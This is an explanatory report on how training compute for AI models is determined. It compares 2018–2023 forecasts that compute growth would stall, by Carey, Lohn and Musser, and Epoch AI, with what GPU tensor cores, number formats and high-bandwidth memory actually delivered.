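# Hardware assumptions in forecasts that AI compute would stall, compared with what chips, number formats and clusters delivered

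## What decides how much computing a training run gets?

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. Researchers track it because using more has tended to produce better models, and because it is easier to count than ideas or data. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates that AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations to train. It estimates that Grok 4, a language model xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶, which is about a billion times as many as AlexNet took thirteen years earlier (own arithmetic).

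Between 2018 and 2023, several analysts argued that this growth would soon slow sharply or stop. Whether these forecasts were reasonable depends on how fast chips were improving, how much money developers would spend on them, and how fast compute had been growing. Breaking training compute into the four numbers that determine it helps keep these factors separate.

### Operations, chips and number formats

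Computing is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. Each FLOP is one addition or multiplication of non-integer numbers, and FLOP/s is the number a machine does per second. A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training it means running examples through the network, measuring the error and adjusting each parameter slightly to reduce it. Nearly all of that work is multiplication and addition.

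A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does thousands of such operations at once. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images, but the design also suits neural networks. An "accelerator" is any chip that specialises in this kind of work, including GPUs and Google's TPUs.

A chip's speed depends on the number format it uses, so a claim about that speed means little unless it names the format. The format sets how many bits each number gets: FP32 uses 32, FP16 and BF16 use 16, and FP8 uses 8. Using fewer bits makes each result less precise but usually lets the chip do more calculations per second. NVIDIA lists the H100 GPU's theoretical peak as 989 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP per second) in BF16 and 1,979 TFLOP/s in FP8.

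The usual way of counting compute ignores numerical precision. In *AI and compute* (2018), its first analysis of the growth of training compute, OpenAI counted any addition or multiplication as one operation whatever its precision, and acknowledged that this made "FLOP" a slight misnomer. A developer who moves a run from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can therefore nearly double its recorded compute on the same chips in the same time, though each operation is less precise.

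### The compute identity

Here is the relation on which everything else rests:

**training compute = number of chips × peak throughput per chip × utilization × time**

Peak throughput is the most operations per second the chip can do in a stated format. Utilization is the share of that peak that the training run achieves. The relation follows from the definition of utilization, so any error must come from the numbers put into it.

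Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters that Meta released in July 2024, makes a good worked case because Meta published nearly everything. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the paper in which Meta's Llama team described the model, training used up to 16,384 H100s and achieved 41% utilization in BF16 at that size. Meta's model card gives the total time as 30.84 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour). Divided among 16,384 chips, that comes to about 78 days. The multiplication is then (own arithmetic):

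16,384 chips × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.41 × 78 days ≈ 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta's figure is 3.8 × 10²⁵, so the estimate is about 18% too high. Another way to check is to count the model's operations, without using chip data. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts training Meta's model at 2,448 billion operations per token (a word or piece of a word). Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives a total of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, consistent with Meta's figure.

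Lost time probably explains some of the hardware route's overshoot. The 41% describes the cluster while it is working, and a cluster of this size often stops. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and another 72 from failures in the GPUs' memory. Some of the gap also comes from how operations are counted. NVIDIA's benchmark notes for the same model give a higher count, which would come to about 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations over the full 15.6 trillion tokens (own arithmetic), probably because they include more of the work of relating each token to the earlier ones. Spreading Meta's total over every GPU-hour on the model card gives an average of about 340 TFLOP/s per chip, or 35% of peak.

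An error of 18% is small for such estimates; OpenAI aimed only to be correct within a factor of two or three. When it could not count a model's operations, it used the same identity and assumed 33% utilization for GPUs. For AlexNet, it multiplied two GPUs by 1.58 TFLOP/s each, 5.5 days and 0.33, and got 0.0058 petaFLOP/s-days. (A petaFLOP/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.) Counting the operations directly gave 0.0054. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 440,000 petaFLOP/s-days (own arithmetic).

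### Which of the four terms can grow

Meta could have doubled the compute of that run by using twice as many H100s for the same 78 days, or the same H100s for 157 days. It could also have waited for a chip with twice the peak throughput, switched to a number format in which its existing chips had a higher peak, or tried to raise utilization. A developer can increase compute much more with some of these methods than with others.

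Utilization cannot exceed 100%, and real runs stay well below that. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) attributes this mainly to chips waiting for data from memory, chips waiting for other chips across the network, and software overhead. Adding chips can reduce utilization further. When Meta went from 8,192 GPUs to 16,384 but kept the amount of text in each training step the same, utilization fell from 43% to 41% because each group of chips had less to do between exchanges.

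Smaller or more awkward runs get a lower share of their chips' peak speed. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of about 21%, with a high of 31%, for a language model trained on Nvidia's older A100 GPUs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady pretraining, or 18% counting restarts, on a variant of Nvidia's B300 with a BF16 peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s. At those rates each chip delivered roughly 405 to 470 TFLOP/s (own arithmetic), against the 400 that Meta got from each H100, a chip with less than half the peak. The two models differ in design, so this isn't a fair comparison of the chips, but it shows that a chip's specified peak can be a misleading guide to how much computing a training run gets.

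Despite this spread, utilization seems to have contributed little to the growth of the largest runs. Epoch AI found that utilization rose only slightly, by a factor of about 1.1 a year, in the 22 models for which it had figures, and it attributes the growth since 2018 to faster chips, more chips and longer runs. Even perfect utilization of Meta's hardware would have given a one-time gain of less than a factor of three.

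Nothing physical stops a developer from training for two years, but chips and methods improve meanwhile, so beyond some length it makes more economic sense to start later with better ones. Epoch AI judges runs of more than about nine months to be uneconomic, and expects frontier runs (those among the largest of their day) to reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Going from 78 days to nine months would multiply training time by about 3.5 (own arithmetic). If training compute kept growing at the rates of the past decade, developers who relied only on longer runs would use up that gain in about a year.

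The remaining factors are the number of chips and the throughput of each one. Engineering and money limit both, though the identity itself sets no obvious ceiling on either.

### The same identity in money

For the money side, rewrite the relation:

**cost = training compute ÷ compute bought per dollar**

Compute per dollar depends in turn on the chip's peak throughput, utilization and hourly price. *EngGPT2* gives all three figures for a small run, with the price in euros. The run took about 250,000 GPU-hours at an assumed €2 each, so it cost about €500,000, and it performed 5.7 × 10²² FLOP. Each euro bought about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP (own arithmetic). If the developers had doubled their utilization, or paid €1 an hour for the same chips, each euro would have bought twice as much.

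A developer can get more compute by spending more money or by getting more compute per dollar, mostly through better hardware. It can also train for longer, but the added cost depends on whether it rents or owns its chips. If it rents them by the hour, doubling the length of a run costs the same as doubling the number of chips. If it has already bought them, a longer run adds electricity and staff costs and keeps the chips from other work.

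Cost figures for the same run can therefore differ enormously without anyone having made a mistake. One figure is the purchase price of the cluster. Another, usually much smaller, is the amortized cost, which counts only the part of the chips' working life that the run uses up. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) uses amortized cost and finds that it grew by a factor of 2.4 a year for the most compute-intensive models since 2016, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 3.1. Anyone arguing that training will become unaffordable has to choose one of these measures, and the choice can change the date of the supposed stall.

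### The trend that started the argument

Much of the early worry came from a 2018 OpenAI analysis, which found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It grew more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. That rate is about 11.5 times a year (own arithmetic), which OpenAI rounded to "roughly a factor of 10". Readers may also see 3.5 months, which was OpenAI's original figure, as quoted by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI.

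OpenAI compared its trend with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Like many people, OpenAI used the name more loosely, for growth in computing power at that pace, which would have given a 7-fold increase over the same period. OpenAI attributed the rest of the increase partly to chips designed for the work, but primarily to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

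This growth looked hard to sustain. OpenAI believed that the largest runs of 2018 used hardware bought for single-digit millions of dollars, and it put the world's total hardware budget at $1 trillion a year. If spending started at $5 million and grew 11.5-fold every year, with no improvement in computing per dollar, it would reach $1 trillion in five years (own arithmetic). The dispute is about how much better chips or longer runs would delay that date.

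OpenAI wrote that cost would eventually limit the number of chips and physics would limit their efficiency. But it thought absolute limits were still far away, and that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would end soon.

Later estimates of the growth rate are lower. Using data to May 2024, Epoch AI estimated that training compute grew 4.2 times a year after 2018 (90% interval 3.6 to 4.9) for models that ranked among the ten largest at release. It recommended 4 to 5 times a year as a general summary, a rate at which compute doubles every five to six months. For frontier language models alone, it estimated about 5 times a year since 2020.

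That is still very fast, but the gap between the two rates compounds. Over five years, growth of 11.5 times a year multiplies compute by about 200,000, while growth of 4 to 5 times a year multiplies it by 1,000 to 3,000 (own arithmetic). A forecaster who started from the first rate was therefore asking whether the industry could pay for about a hundred times more computing than it went on to use. That could make a forecast wrong even if its author had the hardware exactly right. An author who chose the trend well could still underestimate a term of the identity, such as how fast the next chips would be, how many of them companies would buy, or how long training runs would last.

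## What did the stall forecasts assume about hardware?

The best-known stall forecasts projected when the largest training run would cost more than anyone could pay. They based this on the growth rate of the largest runs and an estimate of what the largest run cost at the time. Their main hardware assumption was a single number, the yearly improvement in how much computing a dollar buys. A separate line of argument started from the physical limits of chips.

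### A formula for the date

Suppose the largest run costs C₀ today, training compute grows by a factor of g every year, and compute per dollar grows by a factor of h. After t years the largest run needs gᵗ times as much computing, but each operation costs 1/hᵗ as much, so the run costs C₀ × (g/h)ᵗ. If B is the most that anyone will pay, setting the cost equal to B and taking logarithms gives the number of years until the trend becomes unaffordable:

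**T = ln(B/C₀) / (ln g − ln h)**

If h were as large as g, the cost would never rise and there would be no stall date. But the forecasters assumed g was above 10 and mostly put h between 1 and 2, so ln h reduced the denominator only slightly.

The formula also covers one-time improvements. A new kind of chip that makes every operation F times cheaper divides C₀ by F and adds ln F / (ln g − ln h) years. When costs are rising about tenfold a year, a tenfold improvement adds about one year.

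### Carey's forecast of 2018

Ryan Carey made the first of these calculations in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (July 2018), two months after OpenAI published its trend. He used OpenAI's original doubling time of 3.5 months, which makes g about 10.8.

He based his range for hardware progress on two estimates from AI Impacts. Over the previous quarter-century, compute per dollar had improved tenfold about every 4 years, or 1.78-fold a year. More recently, it had improved tenfold about every 12 years, or 1.21-fold a year (yearly rates calculated here). The more recent estimate was for FP32 arithmetic, so it left out any speed that chips gained from shorter number formats.

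Carey started from a rough cost of $10 million for AlphaGo Zero. At the price Google charged the public for its TPUs, the final run would have cost about $35 million. Carey guessed that Google's own cost was about a tenth of that, and put the whole project, including the experiments before the final run, at $3 million to $10 million. Starting from $3 million would have made his dates seven or eight months later (own arithmetic).

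Carey assumed that a private company might spend up to $20 billion on one experiment, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. The US government might spend up to $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, about the same share as the Manhattan Project at its peak. Under these limits, he found that companies could keep up with the trend for about 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government for 5 to 6.

He then tested the hardware assumption by supposing that specialised chips made computing 1,000 times cheaper, on top of the normal improvement. That added only 3 to 4 years and gave him the upper end of his overall range of 3.5 to 10 years.

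Carey forecast the end of one trend, after which he expected that the largest experiments could keep growing slowly, again at the pace of Moore's law. He called his figures upper bounds because the trend might end sooner if AI research proved less economically useful than people expected.

### A slip in the third footnote

Carey calculated how fast costs were rising by subtracting the rate at which the price of compute was falling from the rate at which compute was growing. Compute was growing tenfold every 0.969 years, or 1.032 tenfold increases a year. Under the slow hardware assumption, its price was falling tenfold every 12 years, or 0.083 tenfold decreases a year. Costs were therefore rising by 0.949 tenfold increases a year, or tenfold every 1.05 years.

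Carey's third footnote instead divides 12 by (12 × 0.969 − 1), which equals 1/(0.969 − 1/12). This seems to be a mistake, because 0.969 is a number of years and 1/12 is a rate per year, so he can't subtract one from the other. He got a plausible answer because 0.969 happens to be close to its own reciprocal.

With the slip corrected, costs rise tenfold in 1.05 years rather than 1.13 on the slow hardware assumption, and in 1.28 rather than 1.39 on the fast one. Costs then reach the private limit after 3.5 to 4.2 years, compared with 3.7 to 4.6 in his footnotes, and the government limit after 4.5 to 5.5 years, compared with 4.9 to 6.0. The most generous case, with the thousandfold improvement, falls from 10.2 years to 9.3. The corrected figures are this report's own arithmetic. They bring his dates forward by three to ten months but don't damage his argument.

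The starting date matters about as much. *On AI and Compute*, a forum post of March 2019, counted from AlphaGo Zero's release in October 2017 and so estimated that companies could sustain the growth in compute for only about 2.5 more years.

Carey expected the largest runs to use 13 million petaFLOP/s-days by the time companies ran out of money, or about 7 million after the correction (own arithmetic). Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released seven years after he wrote, used 5.8 million. The largest runs of mid-2025 were therefore close to, but still below, the level at which he expected the private sector to give up. His trend line would have reached that level in about 2022.

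### The case for continuation

OpenAI had drawn a different conclusion from the same trend. It acknowledged eventual limits but saw several ways for growth to continue for "several more years". Startups were designing chips for AI, and some claimed that they would soon deliver substantially more operations per watt. Most neural-network computing was used to run models rather than train them, so companies already had a reason to own far more chips than any training run used. OpenAI also thought that developers could combine several new methods of spreading a training run across chips.

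Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a stronger claim at the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018) hearing that June. Carey quotes him as expecting the trend to continue for five years on "today's proven hardware technologies", without a breakthrough such as quantum or optical computing. Carey called this bold because, in Carey's model, companies would no longer be able to keep up with the trend by then, and the government could do so for at most another year.

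In the written version, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, Brockman is more careful about the next five years. He says that OpenAI expects the trend to continue and tracks more than 45 hardware startups, but he promises only "substantial increases in compute each year" for that period. Five more years of doubling every 3.5 months would have multiplied AlphaGo Zero's compute by about 145,000, to 2.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2023 (own arithmetic). Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, two years later, is almost fifty times lower. Compute did increase substantially each year, but Carey was right that the trend would not last.

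### Lohn and Musser's GDP dates

The most widely known version of the cost argument is *AI and Compute*, which Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser published in January 2022 through the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. The paper shares its title with OpenAI's analysis and uses OpenAI's revised doubling time of 3.4 months, which makes g about 11.5.

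Lohn and Musser used rental prices, whereas Carey had estimated what AlphaGo Zero cost its owner. A TPU v3 rented on Google's cloud and running at its full advertised speed took 57 hours to complete one petaFLOP/s-day, at a cost of about $450. They then used the trend line, rather than any actual model, to estimate the cost of a run. At the end of 2021, a run on the trend line would have needed just over a million petaFLOP/s-days and cost more than $450 million.

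They first assumed that this price would stay flat. The trend line would then pass the cost of the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion fusion laboratory, in October 2022, and the cost of the $13.25 billion search for the Higgs boson in May 2023. It would pass the annual cost of the Apollo program, about $450 billion in current terms, in October 2024. By June 2026, a single run would cost more than the GDP of the United States.

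Lohn and Musser forecast that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and possibly already had. The GDP date was an outer bound. They thought it improbable that anyone would soon spend even as much on one model as the search for the Higgs boson cost.

To justify assuming flat prices, they noted that computing had not become cheaper since 2017 and that cloud prices for most GPUs had not changed. They also found that Nvidia's A100 delivered only 5% more FLOP/s per dollar than its older V100 in 32-bit arithmetic. They knew that using less precise numbers had made chips faster, but thought this method was nearing its practical limits.

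Under a relaxed assumption, the date when the trend line would pass GDP moved to November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, and to May 2027 if it doubled every two years. According to an endnote, the line would pass GDP by the end of the decade even if compute per dollar doubled every year.

The formula reproduces these dates with one small change. Lohn and Musser let GDP grow by 3% a year, so the ceiling rises too, and ln 1.03 has to come off the denominator. On that assumption US GDP was about $23 trillion at the end of 2021. With flat prices (own arithmetic):

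T = ln($23 trillion / $450 million) / (ln 11.5 − ln 1.03) = 10.84 / 2.42 ≈ 4.5 years

That gives the end of June 2026, and a four-year doubling gives the start of November 2026, both matching their dates. A two-year doubling gives late March 2027, about two months before their date, perhaps because they started the fall in prices from a different point. A one-year doubling gives spring 2028.

To delay the GDP date by ten years, compute per dollar would have had to grow more than fivefold every year (own arithmetic). In the price history they consulted, it grew far more slowly, doubling about every 2.3 years since the 1940s and every three to five years over the previous decade.

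Other inputs could also be badly wrong without changing the date much. Lohn and Musser assumed 100% utilization, which they acknowledged was too generous. At that rate, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would have cost $1.65 million to train, but they thought $4.6 million was probably more accurate. Raising all their costs by the same proportion brings the GDP date forward by about five months (own arithmetic).

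Strictly, they forecast only the end of one growth rate. They wrote that compute would keep growing and that the trend would "probably slow rather than end abruptly". They also gave two further reasons for slower growth: a limited supply of chips and the difficulty of coordinating many processors. But they advised governments to invest in talent rather than try to outspend rivals on computing, which makes most sense if compute is about to become a much weaker source of progress. Their arithmetic didn't show that, because growth in compute can fall a long way below 11.5-fold a year and still be the main difference between one generation of models and the next.

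They estimated that a model with a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-3 would need at least 450,000 petaFLOP/s-days of compute, or 7,600 GPUs running for a year, at a cost of about $200 million. Two and a half years later, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with almost the same amount of compute but fewer than half the GPU-hours they had estimated, so each chip did about twice as much work per hour (own arithmetic). By contrast, the run that would have cost a year's GDP at flat prices would have needed about 10,000 times the compute of Grok 4 (own arithmetic).

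### Evidence that growth had already slowed

By 2022 the trend that these calculations extrapolated was already in doubt. It had always rested on little data. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* counts only around 15 data points in OpenAI's study. By Lohn and Musser's own figures, GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaFLOP/s-days to train, when the trend line was at 20,000 on the day it came out. They nevertheless wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3. They also noted that a trillion-parameter model would have needed about 42,000 petaFLOP/s-days by Nvidia's estimate. If it had been released in October 2021, it would have been a year behind the trend.

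The forum post *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening* described the change more starkly, counting about ten doublings in the compute used for the largest training runs from 2015 to 2018 but less than one from 2018 to 2021. Part of that contrast comes from where the count starts, because a few unusually large game-playing systems had set the record early.

In *Scaling AI* (December 2023), Lohn returned to the question and argued that the data now showed a slowdown. He selected the models in Epoch AI's database that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. Steady exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but a line with a bend fitted these models far better, even after he penalised it for its extra parameters. On one standard test, he put the odds that the straight line was better at one in fifty million.

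He also pointed to the growing gaps between the releases of OpenAI's first four GPT models, which were about 250, 500 and 1,000 days. This is weaker evidence, because release dates depend on much besides compute and there are only three gaps.

Lohn attributed the bend to cost and diminishing returns rather than hardware limits. He estimated that raising a training budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the success rate on one set of programming problems from about 64% to 74%, and that a trillion-dollar run would reach only about 91%. He noted that people were already getting better results than that by using existing models more cleverly.

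*Scaling AI* does not forecast how fast hardware will improve, but its prices reflect assumptions about the hardware then available. Lohn put the cost of training a trillion-parameter model on a matching amount of data at $650 million. He assumed A100 chips at Amazon's standard hourly rate, each delivering 163 TFLOP/s. That works out at about $440 per petaFLOP/s-day (own arithmetic), almost exactly the figure he and Musser had used two years earlier. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the later one allows for realistic utilization, and Lohn noted that long contracts could cut the price to about a third. Still, the estimate leaves out the H100, a faster chip that Nvidia had introduced in 2022.

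Unlike the earlier forecasts, *Scaling AI* described a slowdown in the largest runs as something that had already begun. It did not predict a halt, and Lohn wrote that compute demands "continue to climb". He was probably right about the slowdown, given Epoch AI's later estimate of 4.2-fold growth a year since 2018. His suggestion that companies had become more reluctant to spend now looks much weaker. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though these figures cover all of the company's work, not just one training run.

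### What a slower trend does to the same calculation

If the trend had already slowed, the formula needs a smaller g. Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla made this change in Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* (2022). They repeated Carey's analysis with a doubling time of six months, or fourfold growth a year, and asked when growth would fall back to the pace of Moore's law. They described three scenarios:

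- If computing became ten times cheaper every 12 years, with very little gain from specialised chips, the trend would last about 8 more years.
- If it took 7 years to become ten times cheaper, and specialised chips added 3 years, the trend would last about 12.
- If it took 4 years, and specialised chips added 6, the trend would last about 18.

Without the allowance for specialised chips, Carey's starting cost of $10 million and government ceiling of $200 billion give 8.3, 9.4 and 12.2 years (own arithmetic), so that cost and ceiling are probably the inputs behind the three results. Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla gave the first scenario, slow hardware, a weight of 75%, the second 20% and the third 5%. Their weighted average was still about 9 years, so the fast trend would have continued until around 2031 (own arithmetic).

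They too forecast a slowdown, after which compute would keep doubling roughly every 20 months. They warned that these were "projections, not predictions". Their median projection for the largest model of 2025 was about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is about six times that, so even the forecast that allowed for many more years of the faster growth was too low within three years.

How much the hardware assumption matters also depends on which trend is used. The table shows the formula's results for Carey's figures of $10 million and $200 billion, assuming no one-time gain from specialised chips. All the calculations are this report's own.

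| Improvement in compute per dollar | Years until the ceiling, compute growing 10.8-fold a year | Years until the ceiling, compute growing 4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| Tenfold in 12 years | 4.5 | 8.3 |
| Doubling every 2 years | 4.9 | 9.5 |
| Tenfold in 4 years | 5.5 | 12.2 |
| Doubling every year | 5.9 | 14.3 |

Raising hardware progress from zero to a doubling every year delays the limit by less than two years under the trend that Carey used, but by more than seven under the slower trend. With that slower trend, Carey's thousandfold gain from specialised chips would have added roughly 6 to 8.5 years, depending on the normal pace of hardware progress, rather than the 3 to 4 years he found.

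Carey tested hardware progress well above the recent pace, as did Lohn and Musser. Both analyses showed, correctly, that faster progress would hardly change the date of the stall. But both assumed in these tests that compute would grow more than tenfold a year, and neither tried a slower rate. Their results therefore held up against errors about hardware only if the trend in compute growth was right.

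Changing the growth rate can move the forecast date by many years, even if the ceiling stays about the same. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimated when one training run would cost $233 billion, or about 1% of US GDP. It assumed that compute per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years, well within Carey's range. Simple extrapolation, with costs growing 3.1-fold a year, gave 2032. The best guess was 2040, assuming a cost of $380 million in 2025 and growth of only 1.6-fold a year. Carey had put the limit for a similar sum at 2023 or 2024.

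The formula also treats hardware progress as independent of industry spending, a weakness that no choice of numbers can fix. A commenter on *On AI and Compute* objected to this in 2019, arguing that demand for AI computing would lead companies to design specialised chips, after a delay for development and testing, and that most of the gains would come from chip design rather than smaller transistors. If so, h depends partly on g, and prices from years when few companies bought chips for AI are a poor guide to h. OpenAI's remarks about hardware startups supported the same conclusion. The cost forecasts allowed for such a change only as a one-time gain, and AI Impacts' FP32 prices would not have captured speed gains from shorter number formats.

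## How did tensor cores and high-bandwidth memory speed up a single chip?

Much of the forecasters' evidence on hardware progress concerned 32-bit arithmetic on a GPU's general-purpose cores. By July 2018, when Carey published his forecast, Nvidia had been selling a GPU for about a year that also had tensor cores, circuits that can multiply matrices eight times as fast as the general-purpose cores can do 32-bit arithmetic. Tensor cores suit neural networks because training consists almost entirely of matrix multiplication. They also need data delivered very quickly, so Nvidia used high-bandwidth memory.

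### Why matrix multiplication dominates training

A layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another. To calculate each output, the chip multiplies every input by a separate parameter and adds up the products. In a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, each output takes 10,000 multiplications and about as many additions. The chip then performs only a few more operations on each output, such as replacing negative values with zero.

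The layer's parameters form a matrix, a grid of numbers with a row for each input and a column for each output. A training run sends thousands of tokens through the layer together, and their inputs form a second matrix. Multiplying the two matrices gives all the outputs.

Training needs two more multiplications of the same size for each layer. One calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters, which the software needs to adjust them. The other calculates how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which the software needs to repeat the process in the layer before. Each of the three multiplications takes two operations per parameter for every token, or six in total. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is 2,430 billion operations per token (own arithmetic), within 1% of the 2,448 billion that Zhao and colleagues give. A circuit that multiplies matrices faster therefore speeds up nearly all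 the arithmetic in training.

### What a tensor core does

An ordinary GPU core does one multiply-add at a time, which means it multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. First the chip has to fetch an instruction, decode it and read the three numbers from small, fast stores called registers. Afterwards it writes the result back. The arithmetic is so simple that the preparation can easily take more work. GPUs reduce this overhead by running the same instruction on many cores at once, but each core still has to read its own three numbers for every multiply-add.

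A tensor core does much more arithmetic per instruction. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the first generation, which Nvidia introduced with the V100 in 2017. Each core multiplies two four-by-four matrices, or tiles, and adds a third. The result has 16 entries, each requiring four multiply-adds, so the core does 64 multiply-adds each clock cycle.

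The chip fetches and decodes only one instruction for all of that work. It also reads only the 48 numbers in the three four-by-four tiles, whereas 64 separate multiply-adds would need 192 reads (own arithmetic). It saves reads by reading each number in the first two tiles once and using it four times. With eight-by-eight tiles, it would use each of those numbers eight times, which helps explain why Nvidia built later tensor cores to handle larger tiles.

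NVIDIA (2019) lists 640 tensor cores and 5,120 general-purpose cores for the V100. Each tensor core can do 64 multiply-adds per clock cycle and each general-purpose core can do one, so the tensor cores together do 40,960 per cycle, 8 times as many as the general-purpose cores. At about 1.53 billion cycles per second and two operations per multiply-add, this gives 125 TFLOP/s for the tensor cores and 15.7 TFLOP/s for the general-purpose cores in FP32 (own arithmetic), matching NVIDIA's datasheet.

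Part of the eightfold gain comes from the shorter number format. In Epoch AI's hardware data, the V100's general-purpose cores reach about 31 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so halving the number of bits doubled the speed, and the tensor cores then quadrupled it. In the H100, the shorter format again doubles the speed, but the tensor cores multiply it by more than seven (own arithmetic).

Google had already built a whole chip around the same idea. In a TPU, multipliers arranged in a large grid pass intermediate results directly to each other, so the chip can use a number many times after fetching it once. Epoch AI dates the first TPU to May 2015 and lists its peak as 92 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers. The second version reached 45 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic in May 2017, a month before Nvidia released the V100. The third version reached about 120 TFLOP/s a year after the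 second.

According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, AMD followed Nvidia in adding matrix circuits to its datacenter GPUs in 2020, and Intel did so in 2022. Nvidia's V100 had 5.1 times the 16-bit throughput of AMD's best datacenter GPU in 2017, but by 2025 AMD's best was 12% ahead of Nvidia's. The gain came from a design that several companies could copy.

### Nvidia's datacenter GPUs, 2016 to 2025

The table compares the fastest common version of each chip. "Dense" means the figure excludes the extra speed some chips offer when half the numbers in a matrix are zero. The P100 had no tensor cores, so its 16-bit figure is for its general-purpose cores.

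| GPU | Year | FP32, general-purpose cores (TFLOP/s) | Dense 16-bit (TFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 10.6 | 21.2 | 16 | 732 | 300 |
| V100 | 2017 | 15.7 | 125 | 16 or 32 | 900 | 300 |
| A100 | 2020 | 19.5 | 312 | 40 or 80 | 2,039 (80 GB version) | 400 |
| H100 | 2022 | 67 | 989 | 80 | 3,350 | 700 |
| B200 | 2024 | 62 | 2,250 | 192 | 8,000 | 1,000 |
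| B300 | 2025 | 80 | 2,500 | 288 | 8,000 | 1,100 |

Most of these figures are Nvidia's own specifications, including those in its P100 datasheet. The FP32 figures for the B200 and B300 come from Epoch AI, and Del Sozzo and colleagues estimated the B300's power from the specifications of a multi-GPU system.

From the P100 to the B200, 16-bit throughput rose about 106-fold, while FP32 throughput on general-purpose cores rose less than sixfold (own arithmetic). Anyone who tracked only FP32 would have missed most of the improvement in the chips that trained large models. Lohn and Musser's comparison of the A100 with the V100 had this problem because it used 32-bit arithmetic, in which the A100's peak was only 24% higher. In 16-bit matrix multiplication, its peak was 2.5 times as high.

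Some of the later gain came from using more silicon and power. The equipment that prints circuits onto silicon can expose only 858 mm² at a time, according to Epoch AI. In its Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, Nvidia joined two pieces of silicon to work as one GPU. The B200 has 2.3 times the H100's 16-bit throughput, but only about 14% more for each piece of silicon (own arithmetic). It also uses 43% more power than the H100. Even so, it does about 32 times as many 16-bit operations per watt as the P100.

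Nvidia also gave up some performance in 64-bit arithmetic, which many scientific simulations need. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that Nvidia's 64-bit throughput peaked with the H100 and has since fallen. By 2025 AMD's best datacenter GPU was about 63 times as fast as Nvidia's in 64-bit arithmetic. Some of the progress in AI throughput therefore came from reassigning chip area away from other uses.

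Training speed rose less than peak throughput. In Nvidia's *Tesla V100 Data Sheet* (2017), a training job takes 18 hours on eight P100s and 7.4 hours on eight V100s. That is a 2.4-fold speedup, while the V100's listed peak 16-bit throughput, 120 TFLOP/s, was 5.7 times the P100's. Because the result comes from Nvidia's own marketing, it is unlikely to understate the gain. If the V100 had done the matrix multiplications 5.7 times as fast and everything else at the old speed, the multiplications would have taken about 72% of the original time (own arithmetic). That split is only illustrative, because software also affects how close a chip gets to its peak.

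### High-bandwidth memory

A GPU keeps only a small amount of data next to its cores. The rest, including most of a model's parameters, sits in separate memory chips. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data can move between those chips and the processor. In its technical overview of the P100, NVIDIA called data movement the biggest inefficiency in computing and said that applications spend more time moving data from memory than processing it.

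High-bandwidth memory (HBM) increases that rate with a very wide connection. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, describes it as vertically stacked memory chips with very wide data paths. The P100's connection to its memory was 4,096 bits wide and carried 732 GB/s. Each data line therefore carried only about 1.4 billion bits per second (own arithmetic), so the total speed comes mainly from the number of lines.

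High-bandwidth memory (HBM) needs thousands of fine connections to the processor, more than a circuit board has room for. Manufacturers therefore place the memory stacks next to the processor on a thin layer of silicon that carries the wiring, and enclose everything in one package. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, calls its version of this process CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). GPUs for games usually use GDDR, a kind of memory that sits outside the package, because HBM needs more expensive manufacturing.

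The P100, Nvidia's first datacenter GPU with HBM, had more than twice the bandwidth of the best GPU in the previous generation, which used GDDR, but held half as much data. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that in Nvidia's datacenter GPUs with HBM, memory size has grown about 32% a year since 2016 and bandwidth about 27%, roughly 14 percentage points faster than in those with GDDR.

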